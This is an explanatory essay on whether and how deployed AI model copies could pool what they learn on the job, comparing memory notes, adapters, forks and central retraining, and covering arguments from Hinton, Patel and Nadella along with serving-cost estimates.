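# Pooling learned experience across many copies of a deployed AI model

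## What it means to pool experience across copies

A company that offers an AI model runs many copies of it at once. All the copies in use at a given time, across all customers, make up the model's fleet. The copies start out identical but have different experiences because they work for different people on different tasks. Pooling experience means giving what each copy learns at work to the others. People can't do this directly. An experienced clerk can explain and demonstrate a task, but a trainee still has to practise it. Because a large fleet does a great deal of work in a day, some researchers expect pooled experience to drive much of AI's further progress. Others doubt that pooling will work, or that customers should want it.

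Suppose a thousand copies of a support agent, a model that answers shoppers' questions and can act on their orders, work for fifty online retailers that all use the same payment tool for refunds. The tool rejects dates written as 07/10/2026 and accepts only 2026-10-07, but its documentation doesn't mention this. Each copy sends the first form, gets an error, tries a variant or two and completes the refund. The copy's experience is the record of what it saw and did on that task, including any sign of the outcome. A lesson is a lasting change in behaviour drawn from experience, which here would be sending 2026-10-07 at the first attempt. In most systems running today, no lasting change would result even after all thousand copies had met the same error.

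### Why each copy finds out for itself

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly each unit of the network affects the next. During training, a program takes each batch of examples, computes the gradient, which is the direction to shift each weight to reduce the model's error, and moves the weights a small step that way. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

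A model also draws on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the replies from its tools. The copy that received the error has the error message in its context, so it writes the date correctly for the rest of that conversation. The next conversation starts with a new context and the same weights, so the copy sends 07/10/2026 again.

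Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in early 2026 that developers adjust a model's weights in large rounds before release and freeze them afterwards, so praise or correction in a chat does not change them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the same "train-then-fix" pattern in most deployed reinforcement-learning systems, whose owners retrain only once performance has degraded. When a model makes a mistake, the operator patches the prompt, but the same kind of mistake later returns. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes such a system as "often no better on day 500 than it was on day one".

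Developers freeze a deployed model's weights partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material shifts weights that older abilities depend on, and those abilities can weaken or vanish, often abruptly. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it remains a problem in today's large models. Freezing the weights also guards against abuse. If every piece of user feedback changed the weights, hostile users could train the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users might gradually erase what it started with.

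An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the base model stays unchanged, avoids part of the problem. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a large weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the short sides of B and A are each 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

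### Where a lesson sits and how far it reaches

A lesson about the date format could be stored in a copy's context, in text kept outside the model, in an adapter, or in the main weights. Wherever it is stored, it may help one user, one organisation or the whole fleet. The table shows the example for each combination of storage place and reach. In the "one user" column, the user is a single employee of one retailer who handles refunds with the agent's help.

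| Where the lesson sits | One user | One organisation | The fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The copy gets later dates right until her conversation ends | A team shares one long conversation, and everyone in it benefits while it stays open | No practical equivalent, since no conversation spans all customers |
| Text outside the model | A memory entry loads whenever she opens a chat | All of the retailer's copies load a note on the payment tool | Every copy can load a written procedure from the provider |
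| Adapter | The provider loads a small set of extra weights for her alone | All of the retailer's copies run with the retailer's adapter | All fifty retailers' copies run with the same adapter |
| Main weights | She runs a private version of the model, trained on her own chats | The retailer runs a version trained on its own refunds | The next version of the model sends 2026-10-07 from the start, for everyone |

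Two of these arrangements have names that recur in the debate. A fork is a version of the model with weights updated from one customer's experience, such as the retailer's version in the bottom row. A shared skill is a written procedure, kept outside the weights, that many copies can load and follow.

In existing products, learning stored in a model's weights can be limited to one user or company, and notes can benefit people other than the person who wrote them. OpenClaw-RL, built by researchers at Princeton, runs a model on a user's own infrastructure and trains it in the background on that user's live conversations, according to Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL*. The lessons go into weights and stay with that user. The startup Trajectory does something similar for companies. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory's customers connect an openly available model to their own applications, collect data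 on how well it performs, and let the platform retrain it on the results.

Text can also be shared beyond one user. Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for developers who build agents on its Claude models, keeps lessons as files in memory stores that several agents can share. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of one store for a whole organisation, which agents can read but not change, and a separate store for each user, which they can read and write to. In the refund case, a retailer could put the date format in the organisation's store and a shopper's delivery preferences in the shopper's own.

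Where a system stores its experience also affects how to interpret the claim that it "learns". AI Engineer, in a chapter on continual learning (the study of models that keep learning after release), notes that the first version of a benchmark named CL-Bench compared retained conversations, shortened histories, retrieved memories and notepads, but no methods that update weights. A high score on that version is evidence that a system can keep useful notes, but not evidence of whether a model can store new lessons in its weights without losing old ones.

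The date format is an unusually easy lesson to pool because it fits in one line of text and holds for every customer of the payment tool. A retailer's rule of accepting returns for 45 days also fits in one line, but it is wrong for a shop with a different policy. A sense of when an angry shopper needs a human may apply nearly everywhere, but nobody has managed to write it down as instructions that a new employee could simply follow. Much of the disagreement about pooling concerns these harder kinds of lessons.

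### Records, weight changes and written lessons

A provider that wants to pool the fleet's experience has to choose what to collect. It could collect a thousand raw transcripts, each with the failed call, the error message and the retry that worked, and train one model on all of them. This keeps every detail that might later prove useful, but it also keeps the shoppers' names and orders.

Alternatively, each retailer could do the training at home and send only the resulting weight change. Write w for the shared weights and Δᵢ for the change that retailer i computed. With equal amounts of data from each, the provider would set

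w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₅₀) / 50.

Averaging the retailers' weights gives the same result as training on the combined records if each retailer takes a single gradient step from the same starting weights, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. This is no longer true if each retailer takes many steps before sending anything. The fifty versions' weights will have diverged, and a model with the averaged weights may not behave like any of them.

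The third possibility is to pool written lessons. A person or another copy of the model goes through the records and writes notes such as "send dates to the payment tool as year-month-day". Fifty notes with the same lesson can be merged into one. Anyone can read the note, correct it, or delete it when the payment company fixes its tool, and none of that is easy with a change to the model's weights. But the note holds only what its writer put into words, and every copy has to load it at the right moment and act on it.

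Copies can also send each other messages during a task. With the multiagent orchestration that Anthropic added to Managed Agents in May 2026, a lead agent splits a job among specialist agents, which work in parallel on shared files. If the job were a batch of 400 refunds, the specialist that hit the date error could warn the others, and the batch would finish sooner. But unless something saves the warning, copies that start tomorrow won't have it, so this exchange doesn't count as pooling in the sense used here.

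The same announcement, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), introduced a feature that does pool lessons. "Dreaming" is a scheduled process that reviews agents' past sessions and memory stores, looks for recurring mistakes and for methods that several agents found independently, and rewrites the stored notes. The thousand date errors are the kind of pattern it looks for, at least within one customer's stores. Harvey, a company that makes legal AI, used dreaming to carry over workarounds for particular file types and tools, and its completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests. For that to happen, the agents must have been completing at most about one task in six before. Anthropic gives neither the starting rate nor the number of tasks, so the figure is better evidence that such notes can help an agent that fails most of its tasks than that they improve a competent one.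 Harvey is also a customer of Trajectory, which suggests that it sees a use for both notes and retrained weights.

### What providers did in late 2026

The large consumer products store what they remember about their users as text. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, written mostly when a user asked for it. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through a user's past chats and writes its own notes, and in 2026 it rebuilt the feature around that process. In the new version, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the word "dreaming", but OpenAI's process works through one person's chats, while Anthropic's can combine the sessions of many agents. According to the version of OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* online in October 2026, the feature can draw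 on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Claude's memory is a set of short files, one per topic, which the user can open and edit. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes how Claude updates them during a chat, so that a deadline mentioned in one conversation carries over to the next. Each project has a separate memory. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that on company accounts, memory is off until an owner turns it on, and that owners cannot view or edit an individual member's memories, although administrators can export them.

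Google's Gemini works similarly. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, a Google help page, says signed-in users can store, edit and delete facts and preferences, such as "I don't own a car". 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google had begun to let free users outside Europe draw on their past chats too, as subscribers already could. Google describes both the saved information and the past chats as additional context for a response.

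None of these features, as the companies describe them, would carry the date format from one support worker's personal memory to a colleague's, or to another retailer. The companies also don't describe memory as a change to the weights. A chat can still affect the weights more slowly, through training. By default OpenAI doesn't train on chats from business workspaces, but it may train on chats from personal accounts if the user's settings allow it. Any lesson from those chats would appear only in a later model, and only if it was kept when the training data was selected.

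Frequent weight updates from live use are rare among the better-known products. The clearest case is the code editor Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports new weights for Cursor's Composer model as often as every five hours. AIgazine describes a weekly cycle for xAI's Grok 4.20, in which the company collects user feedback, improves the model and tests it before the next release. That account is second-hand and does not specify what changes in the weights each week, so it is much weaker evidence than Cursor's own description. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the best available source is still Transformer, which stated in early 2026 that the weights of deployed frontier models do not change in use. The lack of any mention in help pages does not rule out unannounced experiments.

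Anthropic's dreaming feature was still a research preview in October 2026, according to dsebastien's *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*. Each run writes a new memory store and leaves the old one unchanged, so a developer can inspect the result before any agent relies on it.

### Three views and five questions

There are three broad views on what to do with the fleet's experience. Supporters of central pooling want providers to merge lessons from many customers into one model that all of them use, so that when one retailer has trouble with the payment tool, the other forty-nine can avoid it. Supporters of local adaptation would keep lessons with the user or organisation whose work produced them, in a fork, an adapter or a private store of notes. A third group thinks that shared skills and ordinary retraining every few months will provide most of the benefit without live changes to anyone's weights.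 The groups disagree on five questions. Can one set of weights hold what many copies learned, or does training on one lesson weaken others in the same weights (known as interference) enough to cancel the gain? What should a provider do when two customers' experiences call for different behaviour on the same visible input, as they would if one retailer still used an old payment tool that accepts only dates written like 07/10/2026? Is sharing safe, and do customers and the law permit it? How much does the thousandth copy add when the first has already found the date format? If pooling works, how much faster would AI capabilities grow, and would the provider with the largest fleet gain a growing lead over its competitors?

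## The case for central pooling: copies can merge what they learn and people cannot

The best-known argument for pooling comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. A person's knowledge depends on the wiring of one particular brain, which nobody can copy into another. When the person dies, only what they have taught others survives. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes teaching as getting the learner to mimic the teacher's outputs, which is "a slow and painful process". A digital model runs the same way on any suitable machine, so thousands of copies can study thousands of different datasets and share the results by averaging their weight changes. Hinton made the same case in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024. According to Nathan Gardels in the magazine Noema, he described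 digital models there as immortal because their knowledge does not die with any one machine.

In an interview for Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, Hinton estimated that copies with a trillion weights pass something like a trillion bits between them in each round of sharing. A spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits, and people convey at most about ten bits a second in conversation. At that speed, a person would have to talk for more than 3,000 years to pass on a trillion bits. Hinton concluded that copies are billions of times better than people at sharing, and he says this persuaded him in early 2023 that AI threatens humanity's existence. The abstract for his University of Bristol *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025 gives the factor as millions. Both figures are rough estimates of how much data can move, not of how much anyone learns.

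The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he listed copying and memory sharing among the advantages digital minds would have over brains. Anyone with enough hardware can duplicate software quickly and exactly, whereas a human child starts with none of what its parents learned. A billion copies of one program could also synchronise their databases at intervals, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. Bostrom added that the copies would need a common format for stored knowledge, so two differently built systems might be unable to swap memories. He was writing about minds that did not exist, and he gave no procedure for combining the databases, though Hinton's averaging is one possible method.

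### From training runs to jobs

Hinton's main example is a model reading different parts of the internet during training. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, described something closer to a workforce in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" has misled people into imagining a finished mind that can already do everything. In his view, people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they learn the rest on the job. His version of a superintelligence would be like a very able and eager 15-year-old. Its makers would send it off to become a programmer or a doctor, and its release would include a period of trial and error.

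Patel introduced the idea of merging. He asked Sutskever to imagine instances of one model learning different jobs throughout the economy "and then amalgamating their learnings". The result would be a single model that could do every job, even if AI systems never rewrote their own software. Patel asked whether this would cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely but that its speed was hard to predict, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. He did not say whether or how the merging would work.

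Later in the interview, Patel argued that a system that learns quickly and runs in many copies must be possible, because humans already do the first and software already does the second, so someone only has to combine them. But this shows only that each property is possible separately. A method that learned from a job as quickly as a person does might change each copy's weights so much that the copies no longer merged well.

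A week later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, outlined a design that he credited to a conversation with the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In this "hive mind", each specialised agent has a general reasoning core plus the knowledge its job requires. The agents return what they learn on the job to a central model, which absorbs it in batches through distillation, training in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Patel gives no further detail, but in the refund example, one agent might spend a month on refunds and another on lost parcels. The provider would then give both agents a large set of shoppers' messages, record their replies, and train the central model to answer refund messages as the first agent does and parcel messages as the second does. New agents would start from the updated model.

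Distillation needs only the two agents' behaviour, so it can work even if a month of separate learning has moved their weights too far apart to average well. But the central model learns only the behaviour that the chosen messages elicit. If none of them leads the refund agent to fill in a date, the central model won't learn that the payment tool requires dates written like 2026-10-07.

By June 2026 Patel was arguing, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that AI companies lose a great deal by not pooling experience in some such way. He estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing goes to inference (running the finished model for users), and that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet a model encounters what organisations need from it, and the mistakes it tends to make for them, only when it is in use. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate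 student who is given ever more classroom case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

### The argument in five premises

These authors don't set the argument out formally, but together they rely on five premises:

1. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they can all apply a weight change that one of them computed.
2. A copy can draw lessons from its own live work.
3. A provider can merge the lessons of many copies without losing most of them.
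4. People cannot merge what they learn, and their substitutes for merging are much less effective.
5. Live work contains lessons that developers cannot get from training material prepared in advance.

If all five premises hold, a model deployed in many jobs should become better at each job than it would by learning from that job alone, and should learn across all of them faster than any group of people could. The evidence supports some of these premises much better than others.

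### What ordinary training already shows

Developers rely on sharing weight changes in every large training run. They give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different batch of examples. After each batch, the groups exchange their gradients and every copy applies the same update, based on the average gradient, which leaves all the copies with identical weights. This is the process behind Hinton's remark that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

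His example is therefore good evidence that copies can pool what they learn from reading before release, but much weaker evidence that they can pool what they learn from their work afterwards. In a training run, the copies synchronise after every step, the developer has selected the text, and each next word gives them an answer to learn from. A support agent works alone for hours on whatever shoppers send, and often nobody tells it whether it did well. Averaging can also dilute a lesson that only one copy learned.

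An opinion piece on the South Korean news site OhmyNews criticises Hinton for blurring this difference. It quotes his image of 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns, and objects that today's language models don't learn from their conversations. It also disputes his claim that copies do exactly the same thing, because rounding and the order of operations vary between machines. This second objection matters little here, since copies in a training run return to shared weights after each step, so the run tolerates small numerical differences. The objection about live learning is more serious, but it describes current practice, which can change. Cursor has retrained its Composer model on live use, with updates as often as several times a day, which shows that this is possible in at least one narrow product.

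### Whether copies can learn from live work

Some of the people who value experience most think the learning method is still missing. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls experience "the focus and the foundation of all intelligence". According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), he said at a Shanghai conference in September 2025 that realising its full power would take continual learning and meta-learning (learning how to learn), neither of which yet existed. Sutskever told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and said he had ideas about the cause but could not discuss them. In December 2025, Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

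If such a method arrives, Hinton has good reason to expect many copies to matter more for agents than they did for chatbots. A developer can push text or images through one network very quickly, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers has to wait for them to reply. If each reply takes a day, a thousand copies can collect a thousand replies in a day, while a single copy would need almost three years. Extra copies can't shorten the wait for any one result, though. If a lesson depends on how a two-year building project turns out, a thousand copies managing a thousand projects will still need two years to learn it.

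Patel's argument that live work is irreplaceable depends on a similar limit. Models need many attempts to learn a skill, so developers prefer tasks that thousands of copies can repeat in identical conditions. In coding, developers can give each copy the same software with the same missing feature. They can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. They can build imitation websites, but this currently takes a lot of labour. No simulator exists for winning a court case or building a business, and the result may take years to arrive.

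This strengthens the premise that there is something to learn from live work, but it also makes the learning harder. In Patel's account, the most valuable lessons come from scarce, ambiguous events that nobody can replay, and current models learn badly from such events. A large fleet helps when many copies do similar work. A thousand support agents might handle a million refunds in a few months, enough to learn from even with an inefficient method. But more copies would not provide more examples of a one-off event such as the 1948 Texas Senate race, which Patel cites.

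Patel also overstates the waste. OpenAI may already train later models on chats from personal accounts whose settings permit it, so companies don't discard all their users' data. Inference also earns revenue. Training on a passage takes about three times as much computation as running a model over it, so a company that wanted to learn from all its traffic would need more chips, not just better use of the ones it has.

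### How much a weight change can teach

Hinton's trillion bits are the size of the message, and a copy may learn far less from a message than its size suggests. Suppose w stands for the model's current weights, x for the written record of one failed refund, and L for the model's error on that record. The gradient is

g = ∇L(w; x),

which depends only on the record and the current weights. Every other copy already has the weights. If the provider sent the record instead, each copy could compute the same gradient for itself. So the gradient can't contain more information about the refund than the record does, even though it consists of a trillion numbers. By Hinton's own figure for a sentence, a record of a hundred sentences holds about 10,000 bits, which is one hundred-millionth of a trillion. A gradient that averages thousands of records can draw on all of them, but the limit is still what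 those records contain.

Training on outcomes alone may extract even less. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, as Sutskever explains to Patel, the model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions before it submits a solution and receives a score. Training then uses that one score to adjust every action along the way. If the score is simply pass or fail, and the model passes with probability p, the average information in a score is

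H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That comes to 1 bit when the model passes half the time and about 0.08 bits when it passes 99 times in 100. A million such scores contain at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, roughly the size of a text file of 20,000 words. Each of those tasks may have taken hours.

Live work offers more than a final score. The payment tool returns an error, a shopper complains, or a colleague corrects the reply, and a method that learned from these events could use much more of the record. Sutskever expects value functions to help by estimating, partway through a task, how well it is going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever adds that a developer could get the same results without value functions, only more slowly.

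A short sentence can be very efficient when the reader already knows a lot. "Send dates as year-month-day" contains less than a hundred bits by Hinton's measure, and it prevents the refund error in any copy that reads and follows it. Sending a trillion numbers gains nothing for a lesson like that, but weight sharing is more useful when nobody can put the lesson into words.

### What people already pool

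People have better ways of spreading knowledge than conversation. After an air accident, investigators publish the causes, and airlines and regulators change the checklists and training that crews use around the world. Most pilots then learn to avoid the mistake without ever coming close to making it. Doctors report unusual cases in journals, and firms keep routines long after the employees who devised them have left. Schools teach in a few years what took earlier generations centuries to discover. Hinton's factor of billions comes from comparing a fleet of copies with two people talking, so it is no guide to how much better copies would do than these institutions.

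Institutions are poor at passing on skill that nobody can put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already made one work. Apprenticeship can pass on this kind of skill, but each apprentice needs months or years of an expert's time, and some of the skill is lost when the expert retires. A model stores tacit skill in the same weights as facts, so a provider can copy both in minutes.

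Duplicating one expert is different from merging several. If one copy became an excellent refund agent, the provider could replace all the others with duplicates of it, but would lose whatever the others had learned. Bostrom had good reason to list copying and memory sharing separately. Copying software is routine, but whether a refund expert and a parcels expert can be combined in one set of weights is still disputed.

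Averaging works only between copies of the same network, whereas human teaching also works between people whose brains differ. When a provider replaces its model with one of a different design, the old weight changes no longer fit. The lessons survive only if the provider has kept the records or distils the old model into the new one, which is the method Hinton calls slow and painful when people use it. In an earlier paper on computer vision, *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), he judged distillation less effective than sharing weights but wrote that "it works quite well", and noted that the networks need not receive inputs with the same structure. A model can also teach far faster than a person, because it can answer millions of questions and give the probability of every alternative to each word it chooses. Millidge's hive mind depends on this faster teaching,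 not on the weight averaging behind Hinton's trillion bits.

Patel gives an example of a skill that written instructions tend to miss. A biologist told him and an AI researcher that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook image classification problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thought this missed the difficulty, because the right judgement depends on how her laboratory prepares its slides. If a copy learned to make that judgement in her laboratory, pooling could pass the skill to every other copy, but a laboratory that prepares its slides differently might then get worse results.

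## The case for local adaptation: most lessons belong to one customer

Suppose the biologist's technicians leave the stain on her slides for ten minutes, and the technicians at a second laboratory leave it on for thirty. The second laboratory's slides come out darker, so a pale brown dot that is probably a macrophage on her slides is probably background on theirs. A copy that learned the task from her would mistake many background dots on their slides for macrophages.

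Supporters of local adaptation think much of what makes a worker useful is like this. Patel expects merging to matter enormously in the long run, but he thinks people underrate how many skills in an ordinary job are specific to one company and its circumstances. He says a worker does about a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge learned on the job, and that these differ between people and from day to day. A developer could train a model to read her slides, but would then have to train another for the next laboratory and another for the next small task in hers. Patel doubts this would be worth the effort.

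Patel accepts that teaching the use of common tools, such as web browsers, once before release is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. The payment tool's date format belongs in the same group. But a retailer's agent also needs to know things that wouldn't help another shop, such as that one supplier often mislabels its parcels, or that a certain manager will approve exceptions to the returns policy. Patel gives examples of such knowledge but no count, so the claim that most lessons are local is a judgement about jobs in general. It is probably truer of a plant manager than of a programmer who works mainly with public software.

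The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that no central authority could run an economy well, because so much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and cannot reach the centre fast enough. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applies the idea to AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes him on each company's "particular intelligence, in Hayek's sense". The comparison is imperfect, because Hayek's planner had to get the knowledge out of people's heads, whereas an AI provider's computers already handle everything that its copies see and do, so the provider can easily collect that part of a firm's knowledge. But a lesson may not be useful elsewhere, and the customer may not let the provider take it.

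### Who owns what the work teaches

Nadella thinks customers should refuse. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a firm has no sovereignty if it can't embed its tacit knowledge in the weights of a model it controls. He said such a firm is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere" (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). He considered the data centre's location much less important.

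Nadella developed the argument in an essay that July. The economist Kenneth Arrow had pointed out that a seller of information can't show it to a buyer without giving it away. Nadella thinks AI moves this risk to the buyer, because a model works better the more a firm reveals to it. The Free Press Journal's *You Pay For Intelligence Twice* explains his view that firms hand over first money and then know-how. He worries most about corrections. When a supervisor overrides the refund agent, the record shows both what a general model would have done and what the retailer knows to be right. Nadella warned, as quoted by ITPro, that if learning flows only one way, economic value will concentrate among the owners of the learning infrastructure. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he proposed instead a "multi-tenant learning system" in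 which each company improves its own models on a common platform.

Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, made a similar case on CNBC the same month. Nolan (2026) points out in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that both men sell the remedy they recommend. Microsoft offers private cloud environments, and Palantir offers a platform that lets firms use any model without exposing their data. Nadella also overstates what business customers give away today, since OpenAI by default doesn't train on chats from business workspaces. He limits his principle to companies, and Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of Business* that he thinks consumers may reasonably give up data in exchange for a free product. His argument is therefore mainly about bargaining power between firms, and it would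 apply even to a lesson that was useful to everyone.

Some evidence suggests that firms will give up performance to keep control of their data. Pathways AI, a newsletter on AI and the economy, claims that most enterprises avoided Anthropic's Fable model, although it was much more capable than the alternatives, because Anthropic kept their data for 30 days instead of deleting it at once. But other causes could explain part of the low use. The newsletter also says that many firms take so long to approve new models that they still run old ones, and Nolan reports that the US government had blocked access to Fable 5.

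### Customer-specific training on sale

In June 2026 Microsoft introduced a service that trains models for one customer at a time. According to Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), the customer supplies documents, workflows and examples of good results, and agents practise in a simulation of the firm's tools, so their mistakes don't affect real operations. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the models. The tuned models stay inside the customer's compliance boundary, the set of systems its security rules cover. The accounting firm EY plans to give an agent tuned this way to 75,000 tax professionals. In November Microsoft also began to license the weights of its MAI models to customers who want to fine-tune them, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*.

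Microsoft says Frontier Tuning raised the task completion rate of its own human-resources system from 13% to 87%, but doesn't give the number of tasks. The service also produces written skills and new software around the model, so the gain can't be credited to changed weights alone.

Microsoft AI's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* lists further results. The software company Optimizely raised a Microsoft model's score on a test of writing code for website experiments from 66.1 to 83.6. The tuned model beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about a fifteenth of the cost per successful result. AT&T reports a similar win on 5G network analysis at a fiftieth of the cost. Woven by Toyota, which develops automated-driving software, trained a model on its past repairs of code that broke MISRA, a coding standard for vehicles. It then tested the model on cases where human engineers had needed to rework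 a general model's repair, and the tuned model got 44% right on the first try. The test included only those cases, so it didn't measure how often the tuned model failed where the general model had succeeded.

The seller chose these examples, but they make it plausible that a small model trained on one firm's work can beat a larger general one at a narrow task. They are weaker evidence that the lessons apply to only one firm. MISRA is a standard for the whole car industry, so other carmakers could probably use many of Woven's lessons. To show that local training was better, Microsoft would have to compare Woven's model with one trained on several carmakers' repairs, and it reports no such comparison.

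### From a memory file to a private model

The simplest way to keep a lesson local is a per-user memory file. The model has to process the whole file, which might run to 3,000 words, before it reaches the first question in each chat, and irrelevant entries can distract it. The newsletter Pathways AI criticizes Claude for ending an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. It also notes that interviewers can't reliably get experts to state their tacit knowledge, even with careful methods, so the biologist's file would probably omit much of what she sees in a dot. But text is the easiest form to keep when the base model changes, because any new model can read the old file, including a competitor's model.

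A per-user adapter could learn some of what she can't explain, such as how she classifies borderline dots. But it needs many examples and one person produces few, so Pathways AI expects disappointing gains from a single user's data. Adapters for many users would also take a lot of storage. In the earlier example, an adapter had 1/256 as many numbers as the matrix it modified. At that ratio, an adapter for a model with 671 billion weights would have about 2.6 billion numbers, and adapters for a million users would take 2.6 petabytes at one byte per number. When the provider replaces the base model, it must also train a new adapter for each user, which it can do only if the user's records were kept.

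Adapting a model to an organisation is itself a form of pooling, because the adapter draws on the work of everyone in the firm. A laboratory with twenty biologists gets twenty people's corrections on slides prepared in the same way, and a firm the size of EY could pool the work of tens of thousands of staff without sharing anything outside. The firm has to decide who may use the result, since a model trained on payroll disputes might reveal them. Microsoft lets people use a tuned model only if they could already see the data behind it. Pathways AI expects separate models for teams and departments for the same reason, which means less data for each. Replacing the base model still means retraining, but for one adapter instead of thousands.

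A full fork can change every weight, so it can absorb more than an adapter can, perhaps a whole technical field or a language that the base model handles badly. It can also do the most damage to old abilities, so the firm must test it accordingly. When a better base model appears, the fork doesn't benefit until the firm repeats the training. Pathways AI argues that some firms will stay on an old model if new ones arrive every month. A firm that holds the weights can keep using the old model for as long as its licence lasts, whereas a provider can withdraw a model that it hosts.

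### What a private fork costs to run

A fork also costs far more to run than an adapter unless its owner uses it heavily. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chips fetch weights from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far. A current AI chip can do roughly 300 of these multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one weight. Providers therefore run many separate streams of text in a batch and use each fetched weight for all the streams that need it.

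In a sparse model, each token uses only some of the weights. Different sequences use different ones, so a large batch still requires the chips to fetch nearly all of them, but each weight serves only part of the batch. If R is the total number of weights divided by the number used for each token, the smallest batch that keeps the chips fully busy is about

b* ≈ 300 × R.

In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* put this minimum at more than 2,400 sequences for DeepSeek V3, an open-weight sparse model. That corresponds to R = 8. DeepSeek reports 671 billion weights, with 37 billion used for each token, which gives an R of about 18 and a minimum near 5,400, so 2,400 is a cautious estimate.

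Fetching the weights takes about as long for a smaller batch, but fewer sequences share that time. At batch size b, each token costs about 2,400/b times as much as in a full batch. A firm with 50 concurrent sequences on its own fork pays about 48 times the full-batch price. A firm with 5,000 can fill two batches, so it pays no more than that price. For a lone user the formula gives 2,400, which is too high because a single sequence needs only an eighth of the weights at each step. The corrected figure is about 300, in line with Patel's estimate of more than 100.

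Few firms have 5,000 concurrent sequences today. If each employee's questions keep a model writing for three minutes an hour, a firm would need 100,000 employees to reach that number, or 5,000 agents that never pause. The firm would need this traffic around the clock, because a fork occupies its chips at night too. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold.

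An adapter avoids most of this cost because the base weights stay the same for everyone. For an input x,

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).

The provider can compute Wx for all customers in one batch and then add each customer's own B(Ax). For example, 48 firms with 50 sequences each make a batch of 2,400. If each firm's adapter is 1/256 the size of the base, the 48 adapters add 48/256, or about 19%, to the weights that the chips must fetch, so each firm pays about 1.2 times the efficient price instead of 48 times. Adapters for individuals save less, because nobody else in the batch uses them. Fetching one for a single sequence adds about 300/256, or 1.2, times the base cost, for a total of about 2.2 times the base cost.

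| Concurrent sequences | Cost per token on a private fork | Cost per token with an adapter on a shared base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 300 times the efficient price | About 2.2 times |
| 50 | About 48 times | About 1.2 times |
| 5,000 | The efficient price | About the efficient price |

These are estimates for adapters of one size, and they leave out the memory that each conversation takes up. But researchers have built systems that work this way. *Punica* (Lequn Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes software that runs many customers' adapters together while the chip holds only one copy of the base model. The software handled 12 times as much text as existing systems when serving many adapters, and added two milliseconds per token. S-LoRA (Ying Sheng and colleagues, 2023) keeps thousands of adapters in a server's ordinary memory and copies to the chip only those that current requests need.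 Both teams used Llama models, which are not sparse, so their measurements may not apply to a sparse model like DeepSeek V3.

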